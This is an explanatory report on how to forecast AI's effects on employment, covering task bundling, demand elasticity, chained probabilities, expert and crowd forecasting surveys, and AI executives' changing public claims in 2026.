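- **Nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need.** A Chinese customer service firm that had used AI for two years still employed human agents, partly because switching each call between AI and people would have been too costly.
- **Doing one task helps with another.** A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better.
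- **It is hard to tell who caused a mistake.** If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, clients and regulators want someone to be responsible.

The travel agent's job was a weak bundle, because customers could easily book flights without an agent. Employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak during the dot-com boom. The remaining agents charge for planning complicated trips, and average pay at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano takes this rise as evidence that the surviving work is more valuable, but the average would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had left.

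Automating similar tasks can raise wages in one occupation and lower them in another. *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) describes research by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson on accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Computers took over routine arithmetic and record-checking in both jobs, but accounting clerks' wages rose while inventory clerks' wages fell. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, wages tend to rise when technology takes over the less expert part of a job, and to fall when it lets less qualified people do the expert part.

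A strong bundle can also protect one occupation at the expense of another. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that a senior job can survive while the less expert job below it disappears. This is a serious possibility for paralegals, because a lawyer who is responsible for a contract might review it with AI instead of giving it to a paralegal.

A forecaster has to judge how strong a bundle is before knowing whether the job will survive, which is harder than judging it afterward. Outsiders may do this badly. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that the number of radiologists is growing even though he knows of no single task at which they beat AI. He suspects that other people's jobs look like lists of tasks mainly because we don't know them well.

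Garicano concludes that AI will not cause mass unemployment in rich countries that can pay for the transition. The model can't support such a confident forecast, because it covers what happens to strong bundles but not how many jobs have them or how long they will stay strong.

### The effect of demand

If paralegals can review twice as many contracts, a law firm needs half as many paralegals for the same amount of work. But contract review also becomes cheaper, so clients may buy more of it. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly clients respond to the change in price. If e is 0.5, a 1% fall in price increases the amount they buy by about 0.5%.

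Suppose each worker's output rises by a factor g, and competition makes the price fall in step, to 1/g of its old level. The amount sold rises by a factor of g^e. The number of workers needed is the amount sold divided by output per worker, so employment changes by:

g^e / g = g^(e − 1)

| Output per worker | Employment if e = 0.5 | If e = 1 | If e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as high | −9% | No change | +10% |
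| 2 times as high | −29% | No change | +41% |
| 10 times as high | −68% | No change | +216% |

In this calculation, the elasticity determines whether employment rises or falls, and productivity determines by how much. Two forecasters who agree completely about AI could therefore still disagree about whether an occupation will grow.

The assumption that prices fall in proportion to the labor saved often fails, especially for support staff. Clients pay for a whole legal service, and paralegals' wages might be only 10% of the bill (another invented figure). Doubling paralegals' productivity would cut the bill by 5%. With an elasticity of 1.5, clients would buy only about 8% more, and the firm would need 46% fewer paralegals instead of 41% more.

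Elasticities are also hard to measure. Richmond asked GPT-5.4 to estimate them for hundreds of occupations. The estimates for software developers and graphic designers were among the highest, while those for teachers were between 0.3 and 0.45. Richmond calls the estimates rough indicators and says they are largely consistent with published research, but cites a study of Wisconsin teachers that found an elasticity of 0.72. If teachers' productivity doubled, their employment would fall by 38% with an elasticity of 0.3, but by 18% with an elasticity of 0.72.

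Richmond combined these estimates with exposure and with GPT-5.4's assessment of how much each occupation needs a human. By this method, 18% of US jobs are at relatively high risk of automation in the short term, 24% may shrink as their tasks change, 12% could grow and 46% will probably change less. The report says these categories are not forecasts of job losses, and they depend heavily on one language model's assessments.

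### Weavers and bank tellers

Bessen's research on textiles shows that demand can reverse automation's effect on jobs. During the 19th century, machines took over about 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, so a weaver could produce about 50 times as much. The number of American factory weavers still grew. Cloth had been so expensive that many people owned few clothes, and they bought far more as the price fell.

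By the middle of the 20th century, most Americans had plenty of clothes, so lower prices no longer increased sales enough to make up for higher productivity. Textile employment fell, and imports later reduced it further. A forecaster who had measured the elasticity of demand in the 19th century and assumed it would stay the same would have predicted job growth when employment was about to fall.

Bank tellers seemed a reassuring case for longer than they should have. Bessen found that as cash machines spread, the average number of tellers in an urban US bank branch fell from about 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in cities. The two changes almost cancelled out (0.65 × 1.43 is 0.93), and the national number of tellers grew slightly.

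People often cited this as proof that automation doesn't have to destroy jobs. But the number of tellers in the United States fell from more than 500,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 by the mid-2020s. Cash machines had taken over one of the tellers' tasks and made branches cheaper to run, but online and phone banking gave customers less reason to visit a branch at all, and banks closed branches. How tellers fared with cash machines was therefore a poor guide to how they would fare with online and phone banking.

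### Combining the links

A forecaster can combine the links by estimating the probability of each one, assuming all the earlier ones hold. The table does this, using invented probabilities, for the claim that AI will halve US paralegal employment by 2031.

| Link | Probability if the earlier links hold | Probability of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do most paralegal tasks | 95% | 95% |
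| It does them reliably | 80% | 76% |
| It costs less than paralegals | 95% | 72% |
| The law permits it and most firms adopt it | 50% | 36% |
| Firms can split off the tasks or give them to lawyers | 60% | 22% |
| Demand grows too little to keep half the jobs | 40% | 9% |

Someone who considers only the first three links could feel 72% sure of a change that has a 9% chance of happening. The table also suggests that adoption is more useful to investigate next than capability. Becoming certain that AI can do the tasks would barely change the 9% estimate, but raising the adoption estimate from 50% to 90% would increase it to 16%.

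The result should also include other ways for the occupation to halve, such as clients using AI instead of a law firm.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also make almost any outcome look unlikely. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. One result doesn't prove that 2% was too low, but a candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than expected, so his chance at the fourth should be higher.

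The links between AI and job losses have common causes too. Suppose there is an even chance that AI agents will improve very quickly. If they do, each of the six links has a 90% chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 30% chance. Each link then has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying six of those together gives about a 5% chance that all six hold. The correct figure is about 27%, because all six hold 53% of the time in the fast case, which has a one-in-two chance of happening, and almost never in the other.

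If AI proves able to do the task, fast progress becomes more likely, so the chance of the second link rises from 60% to 75%. The mistake is to keep using 60% for the later links after the first has held. The chances of the remaining four are 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, and multiplying these five probabilities by the first link's 60% gives the correct 27%.

The number of links can also distort the answer. Someone who splits each of the six links in two and gives all twelve a 60% chance will get 0.2%. A useful check is to estimate the final outcome directly, perhaps from a base rate, before multiplying the probabilities. If the direct estimate is 15% and the chain gives 0.2%, at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

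### Could AI shorten the chain?

Bundling tasks into one job protects workers only while AI can't do the whole job. If an agent could do everything a paralegal does, the firm wouldn't need to separate the tasks to automate them. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* describes Garicano's idea of an autonomy threshold, above which AI takes over completely. Garicano thinks AI is already crossing it for some kinds of writing but is still mostly below it for nursing and store management.

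Agents could also speed up their own adoption by connecting a firm's software, converting its old records and teaching staff to use the new system. Unlike tractors or self-service elevators, they could take on new tasks as soon as those appeared.

The elasticity formula assumes that every extra contract requires some human work. If AI did all the work, clients could order ten times as many contracts without any firm hiring another paralegal. Richmond accepts that automation could eventually overwhelm demand in this way, but says it is unclear how soon.

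People are already delegating more. Anthropic found that a typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in its chat and office products, but only one human instruction in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of businesses' uses of Claude through its programming interface followed automation patterns, compared with about half in the chat product. Writing a blog post is far from doing a whole job, but one would expect to see changes like these early on.

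When AI takes over some of a worker's tasks, the rest may still be hard to automate. An Epoch AI writer gives the example of preparing a podcast. If AI learns to write better questions than the staff, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the interview. People often don't discover such an obstacle until they reach it, so forecasts that reduce a job to one main task tend to be too early.

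Garicano adds that firms need someone who can be sued, fired or blamed, a role an AI agent can't fill. This need will probably protect some senior jobs. But courts can hold a company responsible for its products and software, so firms may need fewer accountable people than they employ today.

### What would change first?

If AI were starting to replace whole jobs, the first signs would probably appear in data on how firms use it. The share of tasks people use AI for would rise quickly towards the share it could do in theory, and people would give it fewer instructions and correct it less. Hiring would probably change next, before layoffs. The table compares this with what would happen if AI took over only some tasks.

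| Measure | AI takes over some tasks | AI takes over whole jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Slows mainly for beginners | Slows for experienced workers too |
| Layoffs in exposed occupations | Change little | Rise |
| Jobs with strong bundles, such as accounting | Hold steady or grow | Shrink |
| New kinds of work | Firms hire people to do it | Output grows with little hiring |

So far, the evidence mostly fits the middle column. The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The original study, a year earlier, put the gap at 13%. The gap came mainly from reduced hiring, and there was no comparable gap for experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap, because some of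 the divergence began before generative AI and the pattern weakens when they account for education.

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations took longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving or losing jobs faster. Massenkoff and McCrory had found no clear rise in unemployment, perhaps because they used a different measure of exposure and earlier data. They estimated that their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point between the most and least exposed workers.

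The evidence on new graduates is mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among graduates with the most exposed degrees. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. These results could both be correct, because the Census Bureau paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, where they still count as employed.

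Layoffs would show up in different data. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow job losses related to AI. These claims could show that firms had begun to dismiss experienced paralegals, but they would largely miss graduates no firm had ever hired, because people generally need a work history to claim.

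## How do careful forecasts of AI and jobs state their uncertainty?

The slowdown in hiring of young workers could fade, or it could be the start of much larger job losses. Careful forecasters allow for both by giving ranges instead of single numbers, describing several possible futures, or updating their estimates as new evidence arrives. Economists surveyed in late 2025 and early 2026 expected AI to change employment only modestly, but they were very unsure what would happen if AI soon surpassed people at most kinds of work.

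### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the US economy in 2030 and 2050. Answering took eight hours on average. They described three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
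- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all of the freelance programming jobs that take five days.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and outperforms freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers.

The scenarios count an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. They therefore specify the first three links between AI and job losses (capability, reliability and cost) and leave respondents to judge the others, such as adoption and demand.

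On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. They also forecast labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The last two rows of the table are conditional forecasts, which apply only if a stated event happens first.

| Economists' median forecast of participation | 2030 | 2050 |
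|---|---|---|
| Overall | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| If AI progress is slow | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 59.1% | 55.0% |

Part of the decline in the last row would come from an ageing population rather than AI. Participation was 62% in early 2026. By 2050, it is forecast to fall by 7 points with rapid AI progress and by 2.8 points with slow progress. Karger and colleagues attribute the 4.2-point difference to AI. That is about 11 million of roughly 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million because the calculation is so approximate.

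Even with rapid progress, the economists expected unemployment of 6% in both years, well below the 10 to 20% in Amodei's warning. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so unemployment can be low even when participation has fallen a lot.

The overall forecasts look undramatic partly because the economists thought rapid progress was unlikely. They expected annual economic growth in the late 2020s to be 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these figures by the probability of each scenario gives 2.5%, which matches their overall forecast. Someone who saw only the 2.5% wouldn't know that the economists gave a one-in-seven chance to rapid progress and a quite different economy.

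The ranges are more informative than the medians. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, gives an 80% range of 45.5% to 61% for labor force participation in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The top of that range is close to the present level, while the bottom would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

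Even this range leaves out disagreement between economists. Its lower end is the median of the economists' individual lower ends, and its upper end is the median of their upper ends, so it describes how unsure a typical economist was. When Karger and colleagues pooled everyone's full range of beliefs, the chance of participation below 45% came to about 14%. A reader of a survey should therefore check whether its range includes disagreement between forecasters or only each forecaster's own doubts.

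Karger and colleagues invited thousands of experts, and the economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location made little difference. The survey page displayed past data prominently, which may have drawn the answers towards historical levels.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

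The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mainly disagree about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts. The table gives the results for labour force participation.

| Source of the variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome at a given level of AI | 85% | 57% |
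| Disagreement between economists about the outcome at a given level of AI | 12% | 40% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 3% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which level AI will reach | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. Their disagreement is almost entirely about what would happen to the economy at a given level of AI.

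A rough calculation shows why disagreement about the pace of AI adds so little to the spread of the economists' pooled forecasts. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Suppose one economist says 6.7%, another says 20%, and both think rapid progress would lower participation in 2050 by 4 points. Their overall forecasts would differ by 13.3% of 4 points, or about half a point. The standard deviation of the pooled forecasts for 2050 was 6.7 points.

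The result would change if people expected much larger effects. In the earlier calculation for paralegals, AI that could do nearly everything raised the chance of the occupation shrinking by half from 3% to 50%, so the forecast depended heavily on how likely such AI was. Two people who both expect AI to make most human work unnecessary will disagree mainly about when. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views.

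Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents could have interpreted "rapid" differently. One economist might picture AI that barely qualifies, while another might picture far more powerful AI. The calculation would count this as a disagreement about economics, although it is about AI. Karger and colleagues think the problem is small, because the written explanations mostly departed from the scenario in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software than in robotics. That is only partly reassuring, since it doesn't show how powerful an AI each respondent had in mind.

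Better evidence about adoption and demand would probably do more to settle the argument, at least for these economists, than another impressive benchmark score. In February 2026, a separate panel of experts gave rapid progress a higher probability but made almost the same economic forecasts.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Economists at Anthropic took a different approach in September 2026. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built a model of the US economy up to 2030, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers try it with their own assumptions. The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. A user makes five choices:

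1. Which tasks AI can do
2. How widely people use it
3. How much of the work it does by itself
4. How much more productive it makes people
5. How long displaced workers take to find another job

The model then calculates the effects on economic output, wages and unemployment. In one illustration, AI displaces 2.5% of all workers from knowledge work by 2030. This total includes 1.8% who have moved to other occupations and 0.7% who still need to. The rise in unemployment therefore depends on both how many workers AI displaces and how quickly they find new work.

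Korinek and his colleagues chose assumptions for three scenarios. In the modest one, AI has an effect like the internet's. In the substantial one, AI can do half of all knowledge work, but people still do most of it without AI. In the extreme one, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself and creates almost no new knowledge tasks for people.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
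| Economic output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Share of output that goes to workers | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total income of workers | $20.3 trillion | $20.4 trillion | $20.1 trillion |
| Unemployment | About 0.1 points higher | Within its historical range | Above typical recession levels |

The third row, total output multiplied by the workers' share, barely changes. In the extreme scenario, the economy is about $10 trillion larger than in the modest one, but workers as a group earn slightly less. Knowledge workers' wages fall by more than 10%, while other workers' wages rise.

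A model like this can show what a set of beliefs implies. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all knowledge work by 2030 and office wages to keep rising can see that the model doesn't produce both outcomes. They then have to change one of the beliefs or explain what the model gets wrong.

But Korinek and his colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is, so these aren't forecasts. No result in 2030 could show that they had been overconfident. The output figures would also be hard to check directly, since they compare the economy with one that has no AI, which nobody will observe.

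The missing probabilities matter a lot. Suppose a reader gives 50% to the modest scenario, 40% to the substantial and 10% to the extreme. The average gain in output is then 7.4%, and the extreme scenario contributes almost half of it. If the reader moves 8 points of probability from the extreme scenario to the modest one, the average gain falls to 4.9%. (These probabilities are invented.)

Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 Americans about the five choices. The typical answers implied output about 10% higher than without AI and unemployment of around 5%, close to the substantial scenario. About 10% of respondents gave answers that matched the extreme scenario, which doesn't mean that the public gives that scenario a 10% chance.

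Eighteen outside economists commented on a draft, and Anthropic lists the criticisms that remain open. Some reviewers questioned whether occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. This is the most serious objection for jobs, because employment could grow if demand rises enough, as it did for 19th-century weavers. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

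The model also leaves out government policy, highly capable robots and recessions. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs found that companies have historically saved layoffs linked to automation for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A model that omits recessions could therefore predict the right number of job losses by 2030 but spread them too evenly over the years.

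### Forecasts that change with the news

A survey or a model can go out of date within months. Metaculus tries to avoid this with its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, where anyone can forecast US employment and revise the forecast at any time. The published figure is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In early December 2026, the median forecast put employment 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035.

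The forecasts have moved since the Hub opened. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported the results of the first round.

| Forecast for 2035 | First round | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | About 3% lower | 4% lower |
| Working week | About 4 hours shorter | About 2 hours shorter |
| Unemployment among new graduates | Doubles, from 6% to 12% | Nearly doubles |

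Because anyone can join, a change in the median may reflect new participants as well as new information. The Hub's main page shows only medians, which don't show the large differences between forecasters, though Metaculus publishes their full distributions separately. One professional forecaster, for example, expected total employment to fall by about 11% by 2035.

Metaculus has written careful resolution criteria. It will use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' counts and convert any new occupational categories back to those of 2025, so that relabelled jobs aren't counted as lost. It is less convincing when it attributes the predicted decline mainly to AI. It bases this partly on the Bureau's projection that employment will grow by about 3% over the decade, which it treats as a forecast with little or no effect from AI. The gap between the Bureau's +3% and Metaculus's −4% is 7 points, but the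 Bureau's projection for 2014 to 2024 was wrong by more than 6 points, and AI agents didn't cause that error.

As a better test, Metaculus has asked forecasters what they would expect if AI stopped improving at roughly its 2026 level, and what they would expect if the economy kept growing. If the predicted decline disappears when they assume AI stagnates, they attribute the decline to AI. Metaculus has not yet published the comparison, and it warns that these questions have longer horizons than most in its track record, so its good calibration elsewhere may not carry over.

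The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. Each month it asks the panel's AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions, and it sometimes repeats old ones. Asking the same people again shows who has changed their mind, which isn't possible if different people answer each time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares a panel's forecasts of AI's importance by 2040, made about nine months apart. The scale places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Across both groups, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a level, while 11% lowered it by more than a level.

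AI soon met or nearly met some of the panel's forecasts about its abilities. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In spring 2026, the median expert expected AI to be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model before that survey had closed.

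The panel's job forecasts are harder to check this early. In 2023, 15% of new hires at 15 leading technology companies had a year or less of experience. By late 2025, the share had fallen to about 7%, and the median expert expected it to stay close to that level until 2040. Some forecasters cited AI as a reason, while others cited the wider economy.

The panel's conditional forecasts are also easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%, rather than the 50% a reader might infer from the median date alone.

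### When a share of people became a probability

The panel's organisers made a related mistake by reporting a predicted share of votes as a probability. In an early survey, they described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios like those Karger and colleagues used, and asked experts to predict what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI. The average answer was 23%. The organisers' report then stated that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

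In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal showed that the share of a panel that will choose an answer is different from the chance that the answer is right. Similarly, a candidate whom pollsters expect to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

Suppose an expert thinks that 85% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it even if progress is slower. (These figures are invented.) If the expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the expected share of the panel is:

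0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

An expert who gives rapid progress only a 5% chance should answer 23%, so the published figure could have been more than four times the probability some experts gave it.

The organisers corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as a predicted share of panel members. But we can't tell from the correction how respondents understood the question. The question and its scenarios filled three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. As titotal argues, the 23% is hard to interpret under either description.

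The organisers had a sensible reason for the unusual wording, which will let them score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The organisers also argued that the mistake did not greatly affect the report's findings. The blogger noted that the mistake concerned only one of 18 questions, and suggested asking for the expert's own probability first, then adding a question about the panel that can be scored. This seems better than using one question for both purposes.

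The 14% from Karger and colleagues has a milder version of this problem. They did ask for a probability, but only that a panel of experts would judge the rapid scenario the best match. If the panel has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly whether or not progress is rapid, an economist who gives rapid progress a 5% chance should answer 14%. Most respondents probably gave their own view of AI, but nobody can be sure.

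### Are such probabilities too unreliable to use?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics, but forecasters of extinction from AI have neither a record of similar events nor a tested theory. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that their estimates are guesses that look more scientific than they are.

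Their argument was about extinction and applies only partly to jobs. Decades of employment data give economists a solid basis for forecasting participation in 2030 under slow AI progress. The argument is much stronger against the 14% for rapid progress and the forecasts that depend on it, because no country has had AI that outperforms people at most tasks.

The panel's benchmark forecasts that were overtaken by events support this objection. So does the 2022 tournament, where accuracy on short-run questions revealed almost nothing about whose long-run forecasts to trust. Even the outcome in 2030 will barely separate good estimates from bad ones. If rapid progress doesn't happen, a 14% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.02 and a 5% forecast will have 0.0025, a tiny difference on a single question.

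One reply is that people who avoid numbers are still guessing, but in words that hide what the guess is. In 1951, US intelligence officials agreed to describe an attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials, later asked his colleagues what odds they'd had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Amodei's statement that AI "could" eliminate half of entry-level office jobs leaves at least as much room for interpretation.

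Policymakers also can't avoid acting on some probability. Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on a programme that would save $10 billion if AI progress is rapid and nothing if it isn't. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of rapid progress is above 10%. An official deciding whether to fund it is therefore judging whether the chance is that high, even without writing down a number.

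This example also shows where Narayanan and Kapoor are right. The programme is worthwhile at 14% but not at 5%, and nobody can reliably tell which estimate is more accurate, so a single survey figure shouldn't decide the matter. But if the programme would save $100 billion, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%, and the dispute between 5% and 14% wouldn't matter. Stating the numbers lets people see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

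Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would help across a wide range of estimates. Retraining for displaced workers may be one, since the case for it doesn't depend on whether 14% is the right figure. About 72% of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues supported it. They expected it to raise labour force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point in their overall forecast and by one point if AI progress was rapid.

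Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Critics could correct the panel's 23% because the organisers had published the figure and the exact question. If the organisers had reported only that experts considered rapid progress "a real possibility", the error would have been almost impossible to detect. Forecasters should therefore keep using probabilities for unprecedented events, but present them as rough estimates and show how the conclusion changes if the estimates are wrong.

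### Saying in advance what would change the forecast

The earlier chain of conditions gave a 9% chance that AI would halve US paralegal employment by 2031. A forecaster could add a range, such as a 90% chance that employment in May 2031 will be between 60% lower and 20% higher than in May 2026. Readers would then know that the forecaster doesn't expect a collapse but doesn't consider the jobs completely safe.

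The forecaster can also say what would change the 9%, and by how much. The next table uses the change in the number of paralegal job advertisements from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. All its figures are invented.

| Change in job advertisements | Chance of seeing this | New probability that employment halves by 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Down by more than 25% | 20% | 25% |
| Down by up to 25% | 30% | 10% |
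| No change or an increase | 50% | 2% |

The possible new probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, have to average out to today's estimate:

0.20 × 25% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.50 × 2% = 9%

If the average were 15%, the forecaster would already expect to raise the estimate and should raise it now. The rule also means that a forecaster who lists news that would make job losses look more likely has to list news that would make them look less likely too.

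When the news arrives, the forecaster should publish the old number, the new number and the reason for the change. It can be reasonable to depart from the plan, for example if job advertisements fell because of a recession, but readers can then ask for an explanation. Planning the size of an update also makes it harder to overreact to one surprising result. If Cotra had decided in January how far a 12-hour result should move her forecast of AI's time horizon, she might not have abandoned an estimate that turned out to be nearly right.

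## What should a public claim about job replacement have to show?

A forecaster who gives a 9% chance that AI will halve paralegal employment competes for attention with people who sound certain. Listeners often favor certainty, and speakers rarely suffer much when a forecast fails years later. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and regulators have written rules against overconfident claims, but these rules rarely apply to an executive who predicts the end of an occupation in an interview, so listeners need their own test. A claim that passes it can still be a warning, because even a modest probability of a large loss often justifies preparing.

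### Why overconfidence pays

People tend to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004), Paul Price and Eric Stone asked participants to compare two hypothetical financial advisers who estimated the probability that various stocks would rise. Participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, whose probabilities were too extreme, to the well-calibrated one.

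Competition can make this worse. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore had people guess strangers' weights from photographs with help from advisers. The guessers tended to choose the more confident advisers, and advisers who had to compete for customers became more overconfident.

People lose trust in a confident speaker when they can see that the confidence was misplaced. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* that mock jurors at first believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one. But when both were shown to be wrong about a detail, jurors believed the witness who had admitted being unsure of it more.

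People seldom check job forecasts this way, because a mistake shows up only years later, and only if someone looks for it. The R Street Institute complains that the research firm Gartner predicted in 2015 that automation would eliminate a third of jobs within a decade, and that the firm has since grown. Gartner sells many other things, so it could have grown even if the forecast hurt its business, but any harm was evidently small.

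A bold forecast can benefit the speaker even if it is very unlikely to come true. Suppose, using invented figures, that a forecast has a 5% chance of coming true, and that the speaker would gain 50 speaking invitations if it did and lose one if it didn't. The expected gain is 0.05 × 50 − 0.95 × 1, or about 1.6 invitations. But under the Brier score, claiming to be certain that such an event will happen would be about the worst forecast the speaker could make.

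Speakers can sound confident without claiming to be certain. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a numerical probability. An economist who says "I put the chance at 10%, and here is why" may therefore lose little credibility by being honest.

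People can have a financial reason to raise alarm about job losses or to play them down. A company that sells AI may attract customers by saying that its product can do the work of half their staff, but the same statement may frighten voters and regulators. In Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026), Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, rejects "doom and gloom" about jobs and suggests that people building AI are too close to it to keep their perspective. He has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, so he has a financial stake too.

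Employers also have reasons to link layoffs to AI. Sophia Velastegui, a former chief AI officer at Microsoft, argues in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* that layoffs can help pay for expensive AI systems, and that AI is becoming a convenient explanation for any staff cuts.

### The executives' changes of tone in 2026

Commentators disagreed in 2026 about whether the heads of the two leading AI companies had changed their forecasts because of the evidence or because they wanted to sell shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reported on May 5, in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, that Amodei had adopted a more hopeful account of automation. Three weeks later, Sam Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. Rogelberg (2026) noted in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* that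 both companies were reportedly preparing initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. The Decoder followed its headline, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*, with the remark that this came "just in time for billion-dollar IPOs".

Altman gave a different reason, which was that AI had eliminated fewer entry-level office jobs than he had expected. Some data supported him. According to Rogelberg, the Yale Budget Lab had found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations, or in how long people from highly exposed jobs stayed unemployed. Altman also said he had tried letting AI answer his messages and had gone back to writing them himself, which is much weaker evidence about the labour market. His change of mind was smaller than some headlines implied, because when he predicted in 2025 that many jobs would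 go away, he added that people had always found new things to do.

Events in the following months fit neither explanation neatly. In the same week as Altman's interview, the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah warned of "a real possibility" that AI would displace labour on a very large scale. On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft IPO documents. That month, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job losses. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies had called for a global slowdown in AI development and filed for IPOs within the same fortnight.

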